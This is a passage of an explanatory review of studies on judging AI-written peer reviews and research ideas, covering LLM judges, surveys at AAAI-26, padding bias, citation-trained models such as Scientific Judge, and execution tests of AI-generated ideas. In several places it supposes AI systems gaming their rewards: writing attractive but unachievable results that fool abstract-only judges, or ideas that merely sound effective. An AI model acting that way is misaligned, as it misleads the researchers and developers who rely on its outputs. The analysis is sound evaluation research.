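These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's reviews only because it recognised AI prose. But rewriting a review changes only its wording. If GPT-5.5 and Claude tend to favour the same kinds of points, GPT-5.5 would still prefer Claude's after the rewriting. Using a judge from a different developer helps only a little, because models from different developers share many of their errors.

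The check of claims is the strongest of the four because it depends less on taste, but it defines error narrowly. According to EconoTimes, a claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. A reviewer who wrongly says that a method is out of date in the field could therefore pass. A true but pointless criticism, such as GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN paper, could also pass.

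Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also criticizes the study for including few qualitative manuscripts and for using dimensions of comparison generated by an LLM. Nobody checked these against dimensions drawn up by people. The second criticism affects the results for the seven areas more than the overall ranking. Erz credits King and Worthington with many robustness checks and a thorough discussion of the study's limits.

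### Editors who haven't read the paper

Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. According to EconoTimes, they hadn't read them at all. An editor who hasn't read a paper can see whether a review is specific, well organised and constructive. But a false criticism can be all of these things, and only someone who knows the paper will notice that it is false. Erz adds that the editors may not have been experts in the manuscripts' fields.

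The check of claims partly addresses this, because it found fewer errors in the AI reviews. But King and Worthington report no comparison by anyone who had read the manuscript. The scientists in the study of *Nature*-family papers had read the papers, and they narrowly preferred the best human review to the one by GPT-5.2, an older model.

*AI as a peer reviewer* (2026), a smaller study at a cardiology journal, also used editors. Two editors rated 118 reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews an AI model had written. The AI reviews had an average total score of 13.20, compared with 11.35 for the human reviews, and scored significantly higher on every criterion except politeness. But all 41 AI reviews recommended either major revision or rejection, while 9 of the 77 human reviews recommended acceptance or minor revision, so an editor might learn little from an AI review's recommendation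 even if the review was excellent.

Editors need reviews both to help authors improve a paper and to decide whether to publish it. Turner argues that King and Worthington's results concern only the first purpose. King and Worthington agree that they didn't study editorial decisions, and they didn't measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews ended up with better papers. They disclosed a conflict of interest, having helped create and run rapidPeer, but its reviewers lost the comparison.

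### Authors at AAAI-26

Authors know their papers better than any editor. The largest survey of their opinions took place at AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase received one AI review. Biswas and colleagues built the reviewing system from GPT-5. It examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), using tools to run code and search the literature. It then wrote a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, covered the cost with credits.

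The AI review had a clear label and came in addition to at least two human reviews. Authors and committee members could then fill in a questionnaire about any review, AI or human, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria they compared, and these were the main differences between the averages:

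| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made suggestions that were wrong or unhelpful | +0.11 |
| Made technical errors itself | +0.22 |
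| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |

The last three are faults, so a higher average on them counts against the AI reviews. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

Respondents considered the AI reviews better than human reviews at finding errors in papers, but also more likely to contain errors themselves. In written comments, they complained most often that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty, significance and impact. They also mentioned nitpicking and excessive length. Among authors, 34.4% said that the AI review raised important points the human reviews had missed, while 37.6% said that it did not. Of the committee members, 49.4% thought that the AI review had overlooked something a human would probably have caught.

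These figures come from a small and self-selected group. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of those reviews. Biswas and colleagues also compared the average response about AI reviews with the average response about human reviews, which came from different people, rather than asking respondents to choose between two reviews of the same paper. Authors made up 29% of the respondents for AI reviews and 65% for human ones. If authors generally judge reviews more harshly than other respondents do, that difference alone would make the AI reviews look better in the overall figures. The separate figures for authors and committee members avoid this problem.

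### Biologists who preferred their human reviews

Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, found nearly the opposite among life scientists. They contacted 408 authors whose manuscripts had gone through Review Commons, a service that reviews preprints without deciding whether to publish them. The authors received an AI review of the same manuscript from qed, a program that breaks a paper into claims and lists the gaps in the support for each. On a scale from 0 to 5, 109 authors rated the human reviews as more critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based. The two kinds of review were about equal on clarity and politeness.

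The disagreement with AAAI-26 is smaller than it looks. Lemberger and colleagues compared one AI review with the combined comments of typically three human reviewers, while each AAAI-26 questionnaire covered a single review. They also used the first version of qed, and in a different field. The study has conflicts of interest on both sides, since Lemberger runs Review Commons and the other two authors founded qed.

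When 98 of the authors voted on possible uses of AI review, the clear favorite was checking one's own manuscript before submission. Very few wanted a journal that relied mainly on AI reviews, even with an editor in charge. Authors seem to like AI criticism best when they are free to ignore it. This also affects how to read the AAAI-26 survey, since Li points out that the authors surveyed did not have to answer the AI review point by point. Li expects authors to think much less of AI reviews if they have to answer every point, and describes seeing one review with more than 30.

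The studies also have complementary gaps:

| Judges | Had they read the paper? | Did they know which review was AI-written? | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (King and Worthington) | Only in a later check | Not told | AI |
| Former editors (King and Worthington) | No | No | AI |
| AAAI-26 authors (Biswas and colleagues) | They wrote it | Yes | AI on most criteria |
| Review Commons authors (Lemberger and colleagues) | They wrote it | Yes | Human on most criteria |

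Only people who did not know the papers judged the reviews blind. The authors saw the labels, so any of them could have judged a review more or less favorably because of its label.

### Padding a review raises its rating

Even when humans write all the reviews, people judge them by things unrelated to quality. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, with a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022. They took ten reviews of ten papers and made a longer version of each by adding useless text, such as repeating the review's summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

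They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs, none of whom had handled these papers, to rate either the original or the padded version of one review, with access to the paper. On a scale from 1 to 7, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. If one person rated the original and another rated the padded version, the padded version would get the higher score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If length had no effect, this would be 50%.

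Padding raised ratings of coverage the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Coverage is similar to thoroughness, on which the AAAI-26 reviews did well. Many respondents found those reviews too long, so length could explain some of their lead in thoroughness, although the complaints suggest that it also annoyed people. Length probably doesn't explain King and Worthington's result, which held up among reviews of similar length.

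A developer who trains a model on such preferences would reward it for padding. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges also favoured longer answers, so replacing the human judges with a model wouldn't remove the problem.

Authors are also biased against reviews that recommend rejecting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other people had rated them about equally. On average, authors rated the review recommending rejection 1.4 points lower. On separate criteria, such as whether the review supported its claims, the gap was 1.0 to 1.3 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

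The AAAI-26 survey used that scale. The human reviews there included scores and recommendations, which authors could resent, while the AI reviews had neither. If authors rate a review without a recommendation halfway between a favourable and an unfavourable one, the full gap is 1.1 points, and three-quarters of human reviews are unfavourable, then the AI reviews would gain about 0.3 points over the average human review without being any better. This is a guess, but 0.3 points is a substantial part of leads of 0.5 to 0.7. But authors of accepted papers also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, so disappointment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

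Ratings of reviews are also noisy. When two people at NeurIPS 2022 rated the same two reviews, and neither gave them equal scores, they disagreed about which was better around 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings. Goldberg and colleagues fitted the statistical model that Cortes and Lawrence had used for paper scores in 2014. They estimated that only about a third of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the reviews, compared with 46% for the paper scores. Replacing reviewers' scores with people's ratings of reviews may therefore make the labels noisier.

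The trial has its own limits. Participants had volunteered, knew they were in an experiment, and gave ratings that had no consequences. People might be more careful when a rating decides who gets an award.

### Who judges the judges?

King and Worthington used GPT-5.5 to judge the quality of Claude's reviews, then used editors' judgments to check GPT-5.5's. Li doubts the editors' judgments and would rather ask authors, but Goldberg and colleagues have shown that authors favour reviews that recommend acceptance. Each new judge also needs checking, and this process never ends if judges can only be checked by other judges.

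Agreement between judges is most informative when they have different weaknesses. The editors are a useful check on GPT-5.5 because they have no obvious reason to favor the same kinds of reviews. They're less useful for checking whether the criticisms were right, since neither they nor GPT-5.5 had seen the manuscripts when they made their main judgments.

Goldberg and colleagues could detect the bias towards length without a better judge because they had added the useless text themselves. They knew the padded review was no better than the original, so any increase in its rating had to be a mistake. The same approach could test an AI judge for any bias that an experimenter can trigger on purpose. But it only works for pairs of reviews whose relative quality is known in advance, so it can't settle whether Claude's review of a real manuscript is better than an economist's.

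Facts about the paper can settle part of that question. Besides surveying people, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers. Their system found 64% of them, while GPT-5 with a single prompt found 43%. This method also needs a judge. Here it was another model, which could look up the answer when deciding whether each review had identified the error.

Such facts are harder to find for the main purpose of rapidPeer's reviews, which is to improve papers. A journal could randomly give authors AI or human reviews and compare the revised manuscripts, but someone would still have to judge the manuscripts.

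## Citations as the community's verdict: Scientific Judge

A citation count adds up the choices of everyone who later wrote a paper in the field, so a developer who uses it as the training target doesn't need to pick a few reviewers, editors or authors to trust. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train a language model called Scientific Judge. It predicts which of two papers has more citations about as well as the best general-purpose models do. Their tests can't show how much of what it learned is scientific merit and how much is popularity.

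### How Scientific Judge learns

Tong and colleagues define "scientific taste" as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with high potential impact, and potential impact as the total number of citations a paper can expect over all future years. By this definition, a model that predicts citations perfectly has perfect judgment. OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605*, the download page for a small version of Scientific Judge, describes the model as fine-tuned for "scientific paper evaluation", although it predicts citation impact.

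The training data come from about 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on arXiv, an online archive. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They labelled the more-cited paper as better if it led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. For example, they would keep a pair with 26 and 18 citations but drop one with 100 and 75. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

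The model reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out some reasoning and answers A or B:

reward = 1 if it picks the more-cited paper, 0 if it does not

The model answers each question eight times, and training makes the answers that score above the average of the eight more likely. If six are right, those six become more likely and the other two less likely. If all eight are right, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that pair. Only the final letter affects the reward, so the model can be rewarded for poor reasoning that ends in the right letter. Tong and colleagues call the approach reinforcement learning from community feedback.

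### How well it predicts citations

In the tests, the model sees each pair twice, once in each order, and has to be right both times. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score 0%. Some of the improvement from training may come from more consistent answers, not better judgment. These are the results for the larger of the two main versions, which has 30 billion parameters:

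| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. Scientific Judge's lead is 11 pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The test pairs are also easier than the training pairs, because the more-cited paper has at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

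A model might recognise older papers that became famous. The test rules this out for 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, which appeared after the underlying model was released, and accuracy on them still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. But Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, when these papers were seven to eleven months old, so this part of the test measures early attention rather than lasting influence.

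Two further tests control for author and topic. The first used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in each pair by the same computer scientist and from the same quarter and subfield. The second used 245 pairs on similar topics, as measured by embeddings of their titles and abstracts. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across these tests and both main versions of the model. Scientific Judge has therefore learned more than which laboratories are famous or which broad topics are popular. It could still favour fashionable methods within a topic, or kinds of paper that attract citations easily, such as surveys.

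The evidence for transfer between fields is mixed. A version trained only on computer science papers improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. After training on all the arXiv fields, the gain on biology preprints was only nine pairs.

### Using the judge to reward ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes research ideas. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with the other seven, as in a round-robin tournament:

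reward for an idea = comparisons won / 7

An idea that beats five of the others gets 0.71. The tournament lets a judge that can only compare papers produce a graded reward.

Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then judged the ideas by majority vote. They preferred the larger Scientific Thinker's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 papers, and for 83.0% of another 200 papers from later in 2025. When Tong and colleagues instead used rewards from a judge without citation training, the three models still preferred the resulting model's ideas to the untrained version's, for 73.0% and 70.5% of the papers. Most of the gain on each set therefore didn't require citations.

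Nobody carried out any of the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They defend using the three models as judges by showing that the models' majority vote picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But unlike the abstract of a real paper, which reports results that someone obtained, an abstract for an untested idea can describe results that the project would never produce. Scientific Thinker may have learned to describe attractive results whether or not they are achievable, and judges who see only the abstract could not tell.

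### Do citing authors qualify as Hume's judges?

Tong and colleagues defend their target with two philosophers of taste, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume accepts that people's tastes differ but denies that they are all equally good. The standard is the "joint verdict" of what Hume calls true judges. If citing authors are such judges, their combined choices might be a good standard for science. Hume sets five conditions, and citing authors meet some of them better than others:

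- **Practice.** True judges have long experience with the kind of work they judge. Most citing authors do research in the field, so they largely meet this condition.
- **Comparison.** They know other works of the same kind. Citing authors usually do, although they may know only the well-known ones.
- **Delicacy.** They notice small merits and faults. Hume also wants them to study a work more than once, but an author can cite a paper after reading only its abstract.
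- **Freedom from prejudice.** Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoReview*, who also train a model on citations, acknowledge that citation practices reflect the prestige of venues and institutions, as well as geography, language, gender and the popularity of topics.
- **Good sense.** Some citing authors reason better than others, but a count gives them all the same weight.

A citation may not be a verdict on the paper's quality, because researchers cite papers for background, for a dataset or to criticise them, and each of these citations adds one to the count.

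Hume also relies on time, because authority or prejudice may give a bad poet "a temporary vogue", while Homer still pleased readers after two thousand years. Scientific Judge learned from citation counts collected by December 2025, when some of the papers were about a year old.

A deeper difficulty is that Hume separates taste from matters of fact. On a factual question, only one of a thousand different opinions is true, however many people hold the others. Whether an experiment supports its conclusion is a factual question, so even a unanimous verdict of true judges would not make the conclusion correct. Hume's argument applies much better to questions such as whether a problem is interesting.

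Hume's own example shows why counting opinions is risky. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them, so they would lose a count of opinions, but when the barrel is emptied, an old key on a leather strap at the bottom shows that both were right.

Kant offers even less support for counting citations. In his account, someone who calls a thing beautiful appeals to a sense that all people share and claims that everyone *ought* to agree, which is different from predicting that they will. Citations record only what people did, so they don't show what people ought to agree on.

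The best reply is that nobody has a list of true judges, and citing authors are at least numerous and mostly experienced. Their choices also resemble those of experts. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a service on which biomedical researchers recommend published articles. It compares articles that at least three experts recommended with articles from the same journal issues that none did. The experts' choices correlated with citations, adjusted for field and year, more strongly than any model's predictions did, and the best model reached 0.63. Citations therefore reflect something that experts value. But the comparison leaves out articles with only one or two recommendations, and experts may be more likely to notice articles that are already prominent. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*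 (2026) instead chooses one trusted judge and models that person's taste.

### Luck, fashion and late recognition

A paper with many citations is easier to find, so it tends to attract more, an effect called cumulative advantage. Two equally good papers can end up with very different citation counts because one happened to get noticed first.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, show what this implies for the most-cited papers. They treat a citation score as scientific value plus an error that comes from things like visibility and social amplification. If both are normally distributed and independent, then

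expected value = ρ² × citation score

where ρ is the correlation between citation scores and value, and both quantities are measured from their averages in the same units. Suppose ρ is 0.5. A paper whose score is 4 points above average then has an expected value only 1 point above average, and the other 3 points are inflation. You and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because choosing papers for their extreme scores also selects papers with large, favourable errors.

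Under this assumption, the more-cited of two randomly chosen papers is the better one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Nobody knows the real value of ρ, but if it were 0.5, a model that predicted citations perfectly would pick the better paper only two-thirds of the time. The figure would be higher for the pairs in Scientific Judge's tests, because they have large gaps in citations.

This argument is weaker against Scientific Judge than against citation counts. If a paper succeeded purely through luck, its abstract would show no sign of it, so training would tend to average the luck out, as it does the noise in review scores. Scientific Judge could then measure value better than the citation counts it was trained on.

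Fashion biases citation counts, and that bias doesn't average out. If papers that mention a popular method get extra citations whatever their merit, the model can learn to favor papers that mention it. Cumulative advantage then widens the citation gap between fashionable papers and the rest.

Late recognition can also bias the model. Some important papers collect few citations for years, so the training data label them as worse than competitors that succeeded quickly. If these papers share a feature, such as an unfamiliar approach, the model learns to give papers with that feature lower scores. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem, suggest modelling how citations grow over time, and say that future work could better recognise distinctive ideas. The bias matters more for Scientific Thinker than for Scientific Judge, because a system rewarded for predicted citations may steer research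 away from approaches that are not yet popular.

### A common signal or a common bias?

Scientific Judge was trained only on citations, yet it became better at predicting which of two ICLR papers had the higher review score. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned something general about how communities value research.

The test used unusually clear cases. Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept only the top and bottom 10% by average rating in each year. The median gap between the papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. An accuracy of 88.5% on such pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on papers near the border between acceptance and rejection.

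Even on harder pairs, transfer couldn't show that the model had learned to recognise merit. Suppose that

citations = merit + appeal + luck

review score = merit + appeal + reviewer's error

where appeal is anything unrelated to merit that attracts both citing authors and reviewers, such as a fashionable topic or a confident abstract. A model trained on citations learns to predict merit and appeal together, because luck is unpredictable. It will then also predict review scores.

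In one possible world, merit accounts for all the predictable variation, while in another it accounts for 30% and appeal for 70%. If the total is the same, citations, review scores and the model's answers could be related in the same way in both worlds, and the model would score 88.5% in both. More data of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the two worlds, because merit and appeal always appear as a sum.

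The result for online attention is evidence for this worry. Altmetric scores combine mentions in social media, news, policy documents and patents, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they measure attention, not scientific quality. Training on citations raised accuracy on the altmetric test by 8.2 points, compared with 11.8 for review scores. The model has clearly learned something that also predicts attention, though good papers may well get more of it.

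Separating merit from appeal requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. For example, researchers could rewrite an abstract in more fashionable terms without changing the study, then check whether Scientific Judge's answer changes. The experiment with Smith and Inoua's manuscript used this approach, varying only the author's name.

### Citations as a test of reviewers and models

Some studies use citations to compare models with human reviewers. *Pre-review to Peer review* found that open models gave much higher scores than reviewers did. It also compared scores with papers' citations after five years. The correlation was 0.14 for reviewers and 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model was also slightly better at identifying papers that reached the top 1% of their field by citations, scoring 0.600 to the reviewers' 0.573 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

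Nobody had trained gpt-oss-120b to predict citations, so this might mean it detects merits that reviewers miss. Both correlations are weak, though. OpenAI also released the model in 2025, after these papers had collected their five years of citations, so it may have learned from its training data which papers became well known.

The same study suggests another explanation. It measured how disruptive each paper was, meaning how far later work cites it as a new direction rather than a continuation of earlier research. Reviewers' scores correlated with disruption at −0.09 and gpt-oss-120b's at −0.21, so both sets of scores favored work that consolidates existing ideas, the model's more strongly. *Pre-review to Peer review* leaves open whether models and reviewers detect different aspects of quality or citations reward incremental work in active fields.

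*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations. The researchers first trained a model on human reviews, then rewarded it for giving ratings close to a paper's citation count divided by five, capped at 10. On 2,365 papers that one venue had rejected and another had later published, the model's ratings correlated with citations at 0.612. The reward does not adjust for field or year, so the model could earn more of it by recognising older papers or popular areas. Scientific Judge's matched pairs largely avoid this weakness.

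Rasool and colleagues report a correlation of 0.776 for the model and 0.492 for the original reviewers among the 1,000 most-cited of these papers. The reviewers' correlation is hard to reconcile with the study's other results, in which the reviewers' average rating was 5.32 for the hundred most-cited papers and 5.06 for the hundred least-cited, with no steady trend in between. Rasool and colleagues describe citations as a noisy measure of attention and offer their score only as an optional flag for editors.

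### Learning from what citing papers say

A count treats praise and criticism alike, but the sentences around a citation often show which it is. Zhang and colleagues built EchoReview to use them:

1. They took papers accepted at five AI conferences from 2020 to 2022 and found later papers that cited them.
2. They extracted the sentence containing each citation and the sentences before and after it.
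3. GPT-4o sorted these passages into strengths, weaknesses and neutral mentions, discarded the neutral ones and rewrote the rest as review comments.
4. GPT-4o then searched the cited paper for passages that supported each comment and wrote an argument connecting the two.
5. A second model, Qwen-max, checked the arguments and filtered out weak ones.

This produced 16,306 training and test examples. For example, if later researchers found that a method failed on large datasets, the model could learn to raise that concern about similar methods. Reviewers often can't discover such problems in the time they have.

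Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, EchoReviewer-7B, on these examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, gave EchoReviewer-7B's reviews the highest scores for supporting evidence but rated some general-purpose models higher overall. Zhang and colleagues also compared the weaknesses that the model and human reviewers found in 233 ICLR papers. Both raised 25% of the issues, only the humans raised 20%, and only the model raised 55%. These figures seem to be shares of all the issues, since they add up to 100%, although the paper defines two of them differently. For GPT-5, the model-only share was 47%.

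Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra issues as early warnings of problems that appear only when people use a method. Some may be, but nobody checked whether the issues were correct. A model that invented weaknesses would also score highly on this measure. The training comments may also contain errors, because GPT-4o had to infer some of the criticisms from indirect signs, such as whether a later paper had adopted the method.

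EchoReview also offers a small test of whether the community's verdict improves with time. Zhang and colleagues trained a second version using only citing papers that appeared within 500 days of the paper they cited. An AI judge preferred the reviews from the version trained on all the citations 52.7% of the time. Those reviews were more comprehensive, while the 500-day version's were more specific and consistent. The later citations therefore made little difference overall, although all the papers were from 2020 or later, so even the longest wait was only a few years.

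## Research ideas: expert ratings, results after execution, and one researcher's taste

A research idea has no results to check, so anyone who scores it has to guess how the project would turn out. The choice of target therefore matters more for ideas than for finished papers. Scientific Judge used predicted citations. Developers have also tried three other kinds of label: experts' ratings of the idea, results after someone has carried it out, and the preferences of a single researcher.

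### Scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses

The largest set of expert ratings comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They contacted scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each paper, one model extracted the scientific puzzle without the authors' own hypotheses, and other models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist rated five of these for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue them. The final data contain 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

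LLM judges reproduced these ratings poorly. When they scored one hypothesis at a time, the correlation between their scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, partly because they gave almost everything a moderately high score. When they compared two hypotheses directly, they matched the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their answers also changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning.

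Training on the scientists' preferences helped a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, predict 62% to 69% of preferences in biology, depending on the criterion. Bao and colleagues point out that this exceeds the 61% agreement between reviewers at 46 conferences. But those reviewers had a harder task, because a different person reviewed each paper and differences in harshness could change which of two papers scored higher. The model only had to order hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The 61% is therefore a poor guide to how well one scientist could predict another's ratings of these hypotheses.

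The ratings also reflect preferences that a developer may not want to copy. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses they considered probable, and rated probability predicted willingness about two and a half times as strongly as rated novelty did. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, although they considered these less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower on novelty, feasibility or probability. All the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their answers.

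### When experts and LLM judges disagree

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared how experts and LLM judges assess research questions, which come before any method or result. They used a model to reconstruct the question behind each of several hundred recent computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and proposed five questions each. For 50 papers, two experts and two LLM judges decided whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious. The experts didn't know which question came from the paper.

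| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The two experts reached the same verdict on 60% of the papers, and the two models on 52%. An expert and a model agreed on only 22% to 40%.

This doesn't prove that the experts were right. The authors' questions came from published, well-cited papers, so the experts may have recognised some of them. The model that reconstructed these questions also had information about what each paper had achieved, while GPT-5.5 had only the earlier literature.

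Sinhahajari and colleagues could still test one reason the experts gave, that many of the generated questions were too narrow. On a scale from 0 to 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how closely each question was tied to a single paper, dataset or measure. GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. The judge that preferred GPT-5.5's questions thus detected their narrowness when asked about it directly, so some of the disagreement may come from what developers ask the judge to assess.

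### Why experts disagree with each other

Experts often disagree about ideas too. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

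Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. It was lower for strong-confidence preferences from before the discussion (59%) and for all preferences from after it (49%). Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal appeared. They estimate human agreement at 77% on the 92 remaining pairs.

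The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs. It matched them on 69% of the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Both the researchers and the models were instructed to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still seem to have given that too much weight.

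Filtering for agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases on which experts most need help. The discussions show what caused the disagreements. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the transcripts:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
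| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Clearer writing, careful reading and a literature search could resolve the misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, which together make up 32%. An experiment could settle many of the disagreements about what would work, but not those about how much weight to give novelty relative to tractability.

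### Carrying out the ideas

The best evidence on how first ratings compare with results comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models and considered the AI-generated ideas more novel than the human ones. Si and colleagues asked whether the AI-generated ideas also led to better research.

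They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

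| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Harsher reviewers in the second round can't explain this, because they would have marked down the human ideas as well. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects the difference isn't statistically significant.

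The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. After execution, almost every reviewer considered the actual results, and many noticed missing comparisons or high computing costs. For six AI ideas, the researchers also replaced a planned study of human participants with automatic evaluation, but excluding these ideas didn't change the conclusions.

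First ratings were only weakly related to later ones, which is worrying for a developer. Among the AI ideas, the more exciting ones even tended to become less exciting after execution. Noise explains some of this, because both scores are averages of a few reviews, but it can't explain why AI ideas lost 1.9 points for effectiveness while human ideas lost almost nothing. That difference is a bias, and a system rewarded with such ratings could learn to write ideas that sound as if they will work. The same concern applies to Scientific Thinker and IdeaScientist.

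The later ratings are also an imperfect target. Novelty ratings for the AI ideas fell by a full point, although the methods hadn't changed. Reviewers may have learned more about the ideas from the finished papers, or disappointing results may have made the ideas seem less original. Only one researcher carried out each idea, so a good idea could have failed because of poor execution. But Si and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in code quality or faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution is unlikely to explain the overall gap. All the ideas were about prompting, and a current model might produce better ones.

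Such labels are also expensive. At the study's rates, executing and reviewing one idea cost about $2,900 in fees, not counting computing. Labelling 6,000 ideas this way would cost around $17 million.

### Training on experimental results

Results can be collected with less work from published papers, which often test several methods on the same benchmarks. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, extracted pairs of methods from conference papers and labelled the one that won on more benchmarks as better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They tested the system on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the model's training data.

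The trained system picked the better method 77% of the time. Untrained models did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. As with Scientific Judge, the system had to pick correctly whichever method was shown first, so some of the improvement may reflect greater consistency.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. The groups' majority votes were right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the system was right on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs, so the size of the system's lead is very uncertain.

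The experts shared only a weak opinion about which method would win, and it didn't help them predict the results. Each expert agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS 2021. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people voting by coin toss would each agree with their majority 69% of the time.

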